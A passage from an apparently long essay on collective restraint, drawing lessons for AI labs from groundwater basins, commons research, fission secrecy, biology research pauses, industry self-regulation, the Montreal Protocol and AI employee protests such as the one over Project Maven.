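Restraint in West Basin then began to benefit Central Basin, where users were still pumping heavily. Underground water started to flow from West Basin to Central Basin, the reverse of its usual direction. West Basin's users had already urged Central Basin's users to organise. When Central Basin's users went to court in 1962, they had a formula to copy and had already paid for much of the research. They reached an interim agreement in ten months and cut pumping by 20%. Their case cost about $450,000, compared with about $3 million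 in West Basin.

The cuts still left West Basin's users with rights to about twice the safe yield. Someone had to refill the basins and keep out the sea, but no existing agency had the necessary powers over the right area. Water users from across southern California helped draft a state law that allowed residents to create such an agency, and voters in the two basins did so in 1959. This "replenishment district" taxes pumping and buys water to refill the basins. The county injects some of this water through wells along the coast to form a barrier against the sea.

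| Who | What they contributed | What the others lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Pumpers and their associations | Shares that most users accepted, and studies of the basins | Knowledge of what each user could give up |
| Courts | An uncertain alternative to agreement, and power over holdouts | Authority over users who refused to sign |
| State of California | Expert measurement, monitoring and a law for new districts | Neutral experts and the power to legislate |
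| Replenishment district | A tax on pumping in both basins | A boundary that covered the whole problem |

An official monitor, the "watermaster", checks the meters and tells every user how much the others have pumped. When the Moneta Water Company exceeded its limit for a couple of years, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to it, and the company soon complied. Ostrom reports that the original parties kept to their limits without formal penalties, although courts had to stop newcomers who pumped without buying rights.

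Nearby basins show how much this success depended on timing. *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California* (Blomquist, 1992) describes an attempt to apply the same formula along the Mojave River, which collapsed after ten years and left many users hostile to each other. Blomquist attributes most failures either to imposing a formula or to moving too fast, before users agreed on how serious the problem was. Higher levels of government can also withdraw what they once provided. In 1975 the state's Supreme Court overturned a trial judge's attempt to use the formula in another basin, so later users had to design a more complicated arrangement.

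Such agreements are also rare. Ayres (2016) counted 24 court settlements, which covered only 32 of California's 430 basins. In *How Transaction Costs Obstruct Collective Action*, Ayres, Edwards and Libecap (2018) attribute this to the cost of bargaining. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's (2018) summary of the findings, collective action failed more often in larger basins with more users and more varied water uses, even after allowing for how much users stood to gain.

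A court settlement doesn't guarantee that the water will last, either. Langridge, Brown and colleagues (2016) reviewed these settlements for the state in *An Evaluation of California's Adjudicated Groundwater Basins*. They found that courts had focused more often on resolving conflicts than on sustainable use, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016), where Langridge worked. A 2014 law now requires 127 other basins with actual or likely overuse to adopt sustainable plans, and the state can intervene if local plans fail. It has done so in the Tule Subbasin, where pumpers on probation faced reporting duties and fees in 2026, according to the State Water Board's *The Sustainable Groundwater Management Act (SGMA)*.

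### When help from above weakens cooperation below

In *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital*, Ostrom reports on 183 irrigation systems in Nepal run by farmers and 48 run by government agencies. Enough water reliably reached the far end of the canal in 53% of the farmer-run systems and 11% of the agency-run ones, even though most agency-run systems had modern steel gates and cement-lined canals.

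Ostrom's explanation is that the new dams made farmers near the source less dependent on farmers at the far end. Farmers near the source can water their fields before letting any water pass, but a traditional dam of mud and wood needs frequent rebuilding, and they don't have enough labour to do it alone. Farmers at the far end can therefore demand a fair share of the water in return for their work. A permanent concrete dam saves everyone labour but removes this source of bargaining power. Lining the canals had the opposite effect on distribution, because more water reached the far end.

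Ostrom's team allowed for differences in size and terrain and added large farmer-run systems and small agency-run ones to make the comparison fairer. Nobody assigned systems to farmers or agencies at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Some farmer-run systems had failed completely. Outside help in Nepal could weaken cooperation even if nobody's motives changed, whereas in the Colombian experiments a weak outside rule seemed to displace people's willingness to hold back.

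AI researchers' influence over their employers also depends on their employers needing their work. AI systems that could do that work would reduce this influence, much as the concrete dam reduced the influence of the farmers at the far end.

### Fishers who move on

A community can manage its resource well and still lose it to outsiders who have no stake in its future. Fikret Berkes and colleagues described this problem in *Globalization, Roving Bandits, and Marine Resources* (2006). The phrase "roving bandits" comes from the economist Mancur Olson. A bandit who settles in one place wants it to prosper so that he can keep taxing it, whereas a roving bandit takes what he can and leaves.

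Berkes and colleagues' main example is the sea urchin, a delicacy in Japan. As fishers depleted the urchins on one coast, buyers turned to another, and new fisheries grew faster than communities or agencies could make rules for them. If a village left urchins in the sea for the following year, outsiders might take them first. The researchers concluded that conservation also needed institutions with broader authority and a global view.

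Other cases support the point about outsiders. According to research cited in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), village fisheries limit fishing mainly by keeping outsiders away. The review also describes Chilika Lake in India, where newcomers began to compete with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s. The conflict turned violent in 1999, when four community members were shot. The national government later tried to mediate, but this had not yet been shown to work when the review was published.

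### Evidence from 91 studies

An author who chooses the cases can make almost any principle look good, so Cox and colleagues searched for studies published after Ostrom's book that tested her principles, including studies that didn't mention the principles by name. They found 91 and rated each one's support for the principles from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine mostly theoretical works averaged 2.33, which means that much of the criticism came from theory rather than field evidence.

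Cox and colleagues also extracted 77 individual cases. They recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles into two parts each, and left an entry blank if the information was missing or unclear. The table gives the number of successes and failures in which each condition was present.

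| Condition | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
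| Monitors answer to users or are users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties grow with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government respects the right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every condition was more common in successes than in failures. Monitors who answer to users had the strongest association with success, and nesting had the weakest. Nesting was present in 87% of the successes and 65% of the failures, and its association with success was the only one not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.065).

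So the principle that matters most for a nested dilemma has the least support. One reason may be that the review recorded only whether several layers existed, which doesn't distinguish a higher level that provides a court from one that provides a concrete dam. The sample was also small, with 51 usable cases for nesting and only 22 for the balance between benefits and contributions. The review relied on the original researchers' accounts, and a researcher who knows that a community succeeded may look harder for the principles there. Cox and colleagues did not study large systems and remained unsure whether the principles apply to them.

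In a 2016 article, *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Jacopo Baggio and colleagues analysed combinations of principles in 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Clear rules about who may use a resource mattered more for resources that move, such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for those that stay in place. Fitting rules to local conditions and fairly balancing contributions and benefits were important in all three settings. If the same pattern held for AI, where money, staff and software cross borders easily, an agreement would depend heavily on who belonged to it.

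### Climate without a single centre

Ostrom argued for a polycentric climate policy partly because local action brings local rewards, such as lower energy bills and cleaner air. Governments can also try different policies and copy those that work, and visible action by some may increase the trust of others. Ostrom did not think this made a global agreement unnecessary, but she objected to waiting for one.

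But local benefits justify only some of the cuts. Where most of the benefit goes to outsiders, a selfish city will act only if experiments lower the cost, it gets outside money, or it reaches an agreement with others.

In the 2018 book *Governing Climate Change*, Andrew Jordan and colleagues examined the wider argument by treating polycentric theory as a set of propositions about local action, mutual adjustment, experiments, trust and the need for overarching rules. The book documents many efforts by cities, companies and national governments, but much less is known about how far these have reduced emissions. Having many local programmes may add little if they mostly pay for cuts that people would have made anyway.

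Another objection is leakage, in which emissions cut in one place reappear elsewhere. In a 2014 article, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 modelling studies and found that an average of 14% of the emissions cut by climate policies leaked in this way. Charges on imports from countries with weaker rules lowered the average to 6%. These figures come from economic models, not observed relocations. They suggest that most of the emissions cuts from partial climate action remain, and that border measures can reduce leakage. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also restricted trade with countries outside the agreement.

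Tiffany Morrison and colleagues raised a different problem in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019). They distinguish three kinds of power: writing the rules, deciding how to apply them, and shaping how people understand the issue. A system with many centres may therefore look balanced on paper while a few governments or companies dominate it. A defender of polycentric governance could reply that a single centre is also open to capture, and that several centres at least give the losers somewhere else to go. The replenishment district in Los Angeles, for example, turned to an agency selling treated waste water when its only water supplier raised prices, and by 1987 it could pay $8 an acre-foot instead of $153. This argument is weaker if the same company dominates every centre.

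### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some researchers have applied commons theory to AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses Ostrom's eight principles to classify shared data, computing power, models and energy. Copying a data set doesn't use it up, but someone has to put scarce effort into checking and hosting it. Harré treats Ostrom's principles as "alignment operators", meaning institutions that change the incentives of people and AI agents so that they cooperate.

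The problem of restraint among labs is more like the pumping race than like a shared data set. A basin's safe yield corresponds to the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a state agency measured West Basin in about four years, and most users then accepted that they were pumping too much. AI developers have no comparable measurement to settle their disagreements.

Bargaining should be easier among the small number of leading labs than it was in West Basin, which had hundreds of parties, although 19 users accounted for about 85% of the water. However, the pumpers could succeed without full cooperation. Water levels rose in most of the basin while Hawthorne continued to pump too much. Similarly, a cut in emissions still helps if emissions elsewhere rise to offset part of it. But a single lab that continues development may reach a dangerous level of capability on its own. An agreement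 that took effect once 80% of the industry had signed would reassure labs that they weren't stopping alone, but it might not prevent a disaster.

Ostrom's communities also had more time than AI labs and states may have. Families farmed the same land for generations and expected their grandchildren to do the same, so they had reason to protect their reputations. The lawsuits took about seven years in Raymond Basin, sixteen in West Basin and four in Central Basin, whereas the whole dangerous period lasts 18 months in Gan's main scenario. Central Basin's interim agreement is a more hopeful example because its users prepared the studies and the formula before they went to court. Labs and governments could similarly agree on how to monitor a slowdown and share its burden before they decide whether they need one.

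Hidden action is a greater problem for AI than for groundwater. A watermaster can check a meter, but people who can see a data centre from outside may not be able to tell what its computers are doing. A lab could also make progress through better methods, without new hardware. The choice of monitor therefore matters. In the 77 cases, monitors who answered to users had the best record, but those users suffered the damage themselves. Much of the harm from AI could fall on people outside the labs, so an evaluator who answered only to the labs might be too lenient. Los Angeles's mixed arrangement may be a better model for embedded evaluators. The court appointed the watermaster, the pumpers paid two thirds of the cost and the state paid the rest. Users could ask the court to replace the watermaster but couldn't do so themselves.

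If the harm might be irreversible, mild penalties for a first offence become risky. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka, many people broke the forest rules during the depression of the 1930s, and inspectors kept quiet because they thought the problem was temporary and the forest would survive. In another village, Shiwa, a single broken dike could do serious damage during a drought, so every adult man joined the nightly patrols until the emergency was over. An AI catastrophe would be much closer to the Shiwa case. Salt in West Basin's coastal wells gave users years to respond, but an AI catastrophe might come without such a warning. Even if West Basin had lost all its storage, replacement reservoirs would have cost about $3 billion, by Ostrom's estimate.

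The groundwater cases are a useful comparison for the race to be first in AI, because California's water law also rewarded whoever took more water sooner. The proportional settlements ended that reward by fixing everyone's share. In Gan's model, much of the labs' haste comes from competition for commercial leadership, which is a reason to want something similar for AI.

Fixing the shares created a smaller race to pump more before they were set. West Basin's negotiators based the shares on water use in 1949, after the lawsuit had begun, instead of 1944. This raised the total from about 44,000 to 64,000 acre-feet and made the agreement easier to accept, but it also favoured users who had increased their pumping between those years. The California Water Service Company, which had helped to start the lawsuit and had not increased its pumping, lost part of its share. It refused to sign but kept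 to the limit. An agreement that capped each lab at its current computing power would give labs the same reason to expand before the talks. A national government could impose an earlier date on its labs, but the United States and China would have to agree on one, and whichever had expanded its computing power faster would want a later date.

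## Earlier attempts at restraint in physics, biology and industry

Groundwater pumpers in Los Angeles could measure their water and sue a holdout. Scientists and companies facing a new danger often can't do either, because the harm is still a guess and no law covers it. Some have held back anyway. Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission research out of journals in 1939, biologists paused experiments in 1974 and 2012, and industries have promised to regulate themselves. Most of these efforts began among researchers or firms, and how they turned out depended heavily on the level above them.

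### Physicists and fission

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split further nuclei. If enough of them do, they cause a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium could split. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that in 1935 Szilard proposed an agreement to share dangerous results only among nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found secrecy alien.

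In March 1939 Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both at Columbia University, found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!", but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Szilard's circle then proposed a scheme to laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

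The scheme changed two of the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. A physicist who withheld his results would lose less, because he kept his claim to the discovery, and one who published would gain less, because members could read his results but he couldn't read theirs.

Prominent British physicists agreed, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper. Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. The main group that had not yet agreed was Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published evidence of neutrons from fission. In April Joliot decided to keep publishing.

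Joliot had several reasons for rejecting the secrecy pact. He believed in open science, and he needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power. An inaccurate press report had also persuaded the French that the key result was already out in America. But much of the problem was trust. As far as the French knew, two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community were behind the pact, and they could hardly believe that everyone would keep to it. Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, Smyth explains that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that a small foreign-born group had to lead the effort. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more plausible.

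The Columbia group then published too. On 22 April the French reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The report convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and prompted official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

A second attempt succeeded a year later. In April 1940 Szilard asked a US government committee for help with secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged this in June, while the German army was overrunning France. Through a committee of the National Research Council, he asked journal editors to send him all papers on fission before publication. His committee held back the sensitive ones and promised to publish them eventually, with their original dates and a note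 on the authors' public spirit. Within weeks it controlled what American physicists published on fission.

Szilard and others had already held back several papers individually. One contained Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart believes that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *New report* (2015), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, concludes more cautiously that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, since the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

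The US government later took over the secrecy and the research, and built the bomb. The physicists had restricted publication but not research, and Szilard and Albert Einstein had even alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of nuclear weapons in 1939. The physicists cooperated within one camp to protect its lead over another, much like the armies in the hierarchical public-goods game, and this offered no way to stop the race between states.

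### Recombinant DNA and the power of a funder

In 1974 biologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist, had planned experiments with a virus that causes tumours in animals. He postponed them after a colleague, Robert Pollack, pointed out that laboratory workers might be at risk if the virus's genes got into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.

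Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before a third type, which put other animal DNA into bacteria. They acknowledged that they had few data and were judging a potential risk. To end the pause, they proposed an international meeting early the next year and safety guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven signatories, so some of the people asking for restraint would give up a lot themselves.

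Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The NIH issued these rules in July 1976, with precautions that depended on the type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million were expected to survive outside the laboratory.

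Congress and state legislatures considered several laws on recombinant DNA research, but none passed. The NIH could enforce its rules without one because it paid for the vast majority of the projects and could withhold its money. Biologists who ignored the rules risked losing their funding, so those who followed them had less reason to fear that a careless rival would get ahead. The NIH could also amend the rules, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

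Asilomar's happy ending makes it a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The pause covered a few kinds of experiment for some months. It did not test whether biologists would hold back for ten years from work that really was dangerous and very profitable.

### The bird flu pause

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can kill people but rarely spreads between them. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered it so that it could spread among mammals, and in December 2011 a US advisory board urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to omit key details from the two groups' papers. The following month, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days.

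The pause lasted a year. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that the advisory board reversed itself in March 2012, although six of its 18 members still opposed publishing some of Fouchier's details, and that both papers appeared in full within three months. The researchers had therefore stopped new experiments but published the information that caused the alarm.

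In January 2013, 40 scientists declared the pause on H5N1 avian influenza transmission research over in countries that had settled their safety rules. Those rules differed between countries. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) reported in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced version of the second-highest level of containment, while Canada required the highest. The United States and Japan had not finished their reviews, but the scientists decided not to wait because they didn't know how long the American review would take.

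Kawaoka could not restart his research because he depended on US government money, and the government was still writing its funding conditions, as WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) reported. Fouchier also received US funds, but he planned to resume within weeks the work that the NIH didn't fund. As a funder, the NIH had been able to keep recombinant DNA researchers under common rules, but it could now restrict only some of the experiments in Fouchier's laboratory.

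Opinions differed on what the year had achieved. The heads of the NIH and its infectious disease institute, Collins and Fauci, praised the researchers for allowing time to think. Kawaoka argued that the virus already posed a risk in nature and that not studying it was dangerous too. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and critic of the work, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because there had been no independent assessment of the risks and benefits. The editors of *Nature* also regretted the lack of one. The flu researchers decided for themselves that their pause had served its purpose, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had passed their recommendations to a funder that wrote the rules.

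In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It lifted the halt in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such proposals. President Trump ordered another suspension in May 2025. These policies have worked mainly through federal grants, so they have had much less effect on research that other governments or private funders pay for.

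### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote a utility executive who told his fellow chief executives that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Electricity can come from other fuels, so after another accident the public might demand the closure of every nuclear plant. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with finance, where companies have had less reason to police each other because people think the economy can't do without financial firms.

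That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams inspect every American nuclear plant about every two years. At a yearly meeting, the chief executives together see every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). One executive called this "management by embarrassment". INPO at first sent its written reports to the whole industry, but inspectors softened their language to protect the companies. It now gives each report only to the plant's owner, which has made the reports franker but keeps them from the public.

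Embarrassment did not always make owners fix problems. From 1984 INPO's inspectors repeatedly found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some operators slept on the job, and its owner did little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and the top managers lost their jobs. The industry's mutual insurer adds to the pressure on owners by charging less for plants with good INPO grades. An owner that left INPO would have to prove it had equally good oversight or risk losing its coverage.

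The safety record improved a great deal. The United States has had no major nuclear accident since Three Mile Island in 1979, and the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after that accident than before it. American reactors produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Taylor and Wolak acknowledge that INPO was not the only cause. The NRC also changed its oversight, a few experienced companies took over many of the plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running.

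Pricing could also undo some of the progress. A utility allowed to charge only enough to recover its costs gains little by taking risks. In an open electricity market, prices can jump from about $55 a megawatt-hour to $3,000, while a reactor costs about $15 a megawatt-hour to run. A 1,000-megawatt reactor then earns nearly $3 million an hour above its running costs, instead of $40,000. Taylor and Wolak worry that an owner might keep a reactor running during a price spike when it would otherwise have shut it down for safety reasons.

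INPO now faces newcomers who did not live through Three Mile Island. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, though several others said they might join later. Meanwhile, the NRC planned fewer inspections, which its chair justified partly by the industry's strong safety culture. The industry's success had become a reason for the state to reduce its oversight, even though INPO's authority had rested partly on the NRC's power to close a plant.

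### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry had a similar motive for policing itself. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies as a group. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association required its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Companies graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

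In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and treated anything above the prediction as poor performance.

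Firms that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They therefore hesitated to say that the programme did harm, and were more confident that it had not helped. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace.

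*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a more negative conclusion, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The study used data up to 2001 and tried to account for dirtier firms choosing to join.

King and Lenox suspect that the chemical industry was protecting its reputation rather than the environment. Overfishing directly hurts the fishers who do it, but pollution hurt chemical companies mainly by damaging their shared reputation, which they could repair with publicity as well as with cleaner plants. A common badge also made it harder for outsiders to tell good firms from bad ones. The companies may have solved a collective action problem among themselves at the expense of their neighbours.

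In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial checks among the features of effective self-regulation programmes, along with pressure from governments or campaigners and a forum for revising the rules. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants before and after the change, and their preliminary results showed no significant effect. The certifiers checked whether a company had a system for managing its pollution, not how much it emitted. An evaluator of AI labs could make the same mistake by confirming that a lab has a safety process without testing whether its models are safe.

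### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how the leading chemical firms that made CFCs first opposed a binding international agreement and later supported one. Governments signed the agreement in Montreal in 1987.

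Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain the change of mind through the case of DuPont, the world's dominant CFC producer. CFCs were becoming less profitable, scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer, and the United States was threatening to regulate. US rules alone would have burdened DuPont but not its foreign competitors, whereas international rules would bind those competitors too and create a market for substitutes, which promised higher profits. In Putnam's terms, pressure at home helped turn a powerful domestic opponent into a supporter, which made ratification easier.

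Members also had to ban trade in the controlled substances with non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join and made it less attractive to move production abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that joining costs a country 3 and that an outsider loses 0.1 in trade for every member. With 20 members, an outsider loses 2 and is better off staying out. With 46 members, it loses 4.6, so it joins, and each new member increases the loss for the countries still outside.

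According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, the first 46 countries to ratify the Montreal Protocol included all the major producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, and every country had ratified it by 2009. Poorer countries received financial help. Researchers have found evidence that some countries may have broken their commitments in recent years. But a small breach does little damage to the ozone layer, so the other members have time to respond.

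The levels supported one another in this case. The threat of national rules made firms want a treaty, their support made it easier to agree, and the treaty enlarged the market for their new products. AI labs lack this last incentive. DuPont could replace CFCs with other products for the same customers, but a lab that delays a more capable model has no obvious substitute to offer.

### Leverage, outsiders and memory

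The table separates the two attempts at fission secrecy, because they had such different results.

| Attempt | Leverage over those taking part | Who was outside | Could others see a breach? | Support from the level above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Almost none | Joliot's team, German and Soviet physicists | Yes, in print | None | Collapsed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Journal editors | Physicists in other countries | Yes, in print | A committee, later the government | Lasted until state secrecy replaced it |
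| Recombinant DNA | Main funder | Few | Partly | NIH rules | Pause became lasting rules |
| H5N1 | Funder of some of the work | Researchers with other funds | Partly | Varied by country | Ended after a year |
| INPO | Regulator and insurer | Nobody until recently | Yes, through inspections | Strong, now weakening | In place since 1979 |
| Responsible Care | Expulsion, never used | Most firms, but a minority of output | Emissions yes, effort no | Little | Programme lasted, with little sign of restraint |
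| Montreal Protocol | Trade bans and aid | Few, then none | Mostly | Governments made the rules | Lasting |

The clearest difference between the attempts that lasted and those that did not is that, in the lasting ones, somebody controlled something participants could not easily do without, such as grants, insurance, access to journals or foreign markets. Detecting a breach was much less useful without this leverage. Everyone could read Joliot's papers in 1939, and anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions, but neither Joliot nor the chemical companies faced much of a penalty. The number of outsiders mattered less than what they could do. One French team ended the first attempt at fission secrecy, while hundreds of small chemical firms outside Responsible Care did not prevent its members from reducing their pollution.

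Attempts at restraint usually got their leverage from support at a higher level, but Breit's committee is a partial exception. It relied on the cooperation of editors and the shock of the war, without government participation, and it only had to last until the state took over.

These cases can't establish that leverage was the cause. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and the table has only seven rows. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a government that backs an agreement often provides money and inspectors. Some problems were easier than others. Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, and CFCs had profitable substitutes, so weaker arrangements might also have worked in those two cases.

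The choice of cases is also a problem, since people write about Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol partly because they succeeded. If scientists and companies had made 100 attempts at restraint and 20 had lasted, historians might have recorded all 20 successes but only eight of the 80 failures. A reader of those 28 cases might conclude that restraint works 71% of the time instead of 20%. Szilard's failed proposal of 1935 would probably be forgotten if uranium had not turned out to split. Some successes are probably missing too, because a few researchers who quietly agree not to try something dangerous may leave no record of having considered it.

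## How AI researchers and employees have acted together

Unlike the physicists of 1939 and the biologists of 1974, a researcher at a leading AI lab usually can't withhold her own results, because the lab owns the models and decides when to train and release them. She can argue inside the company, refuse a task, resign or speak out in public, and all of these work better if colleagues join her.

### Why nobody wants to go first

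People who stay on a project that worries them often say that someone else would do the work anyway. How true this is depends on the job. If a hundred people could do an employee's work, her refusal may delay the lab by a few days, but if only three could, it may delay the lab by months. Her replacement may also be less careful than she is.

Leaving also reduces an employee's influence. An employee who stays knows what the lab is doing and can object to its next decision, whereas resigning can put pressure on the lab only once. AI companies pay partly in equity that "vests" (becomes the employee's own) over time, so leaving early is expensive, and the people who stay gain when the company's value rises. Departing employees may also have to promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how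 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise of this kind, putting nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Suppose an employee values having objected at 2, for reasons of conscience. If she objects alone, she loses 5 in standing. If at least four colleagues join her, she loses only 1, because a lab can't easily punish five people at once. Her net payoff is therefore −3 if she objects alone, 1 if she objects with them and 0 if she stays silent. She should object if she thinks the chance that enough colleagues will join her is above three quarters, which makes this an assurance game. (Any change in the lab's plans benefits her whether or not she objected, so it doesn't affect the comparison unless her objection decides the outcome.) If she values having objected at only 0.5, she loses by objecting even with colleagues,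 so information about what they will do won't change her choice.

In the assurance case, information can help a lot. Imagine eight of the ten researchers on a team are worried, but each thinks only one or two others are. Privately emailing each researcher the true number may not be enough, because none of them knows whether the others received it. If a manager reads the number aloud at a meeting, everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Game theorists call this *common knowledge*. An open letter can create it too. The organisers can make signing safer by keeping the names secret until enough people have signed, which makes each signature a conditional commitment.

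### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. Eventually about 4,000 had signed, or roughly one employee in twenty, and about a dozen people resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai then published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

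The protest very probably caused Google's withdrawal, because executives had defended the contract until then. Google also had good reason to give way, since the contract was tiny compared with its advertising business and the engineers who objected were hard to replace. But the drone programme continued with other contractors, including Palantir, so the employees had much less effect on what the military did than on what Google did. This is the kind of leakage that worries people who try to restrain a single lab.

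In February 2025 Google dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the new principles partly by citing global competition for leadership in AI, in which they thought democracies should lead. Rivalry between states thus helped to undo what employees had won seven years earlier. Protest had also become riskier for staff by then, since Google had fired dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over military uses of its models, it was the company's management that refused.

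### OpenAI's staff defend their chief executive

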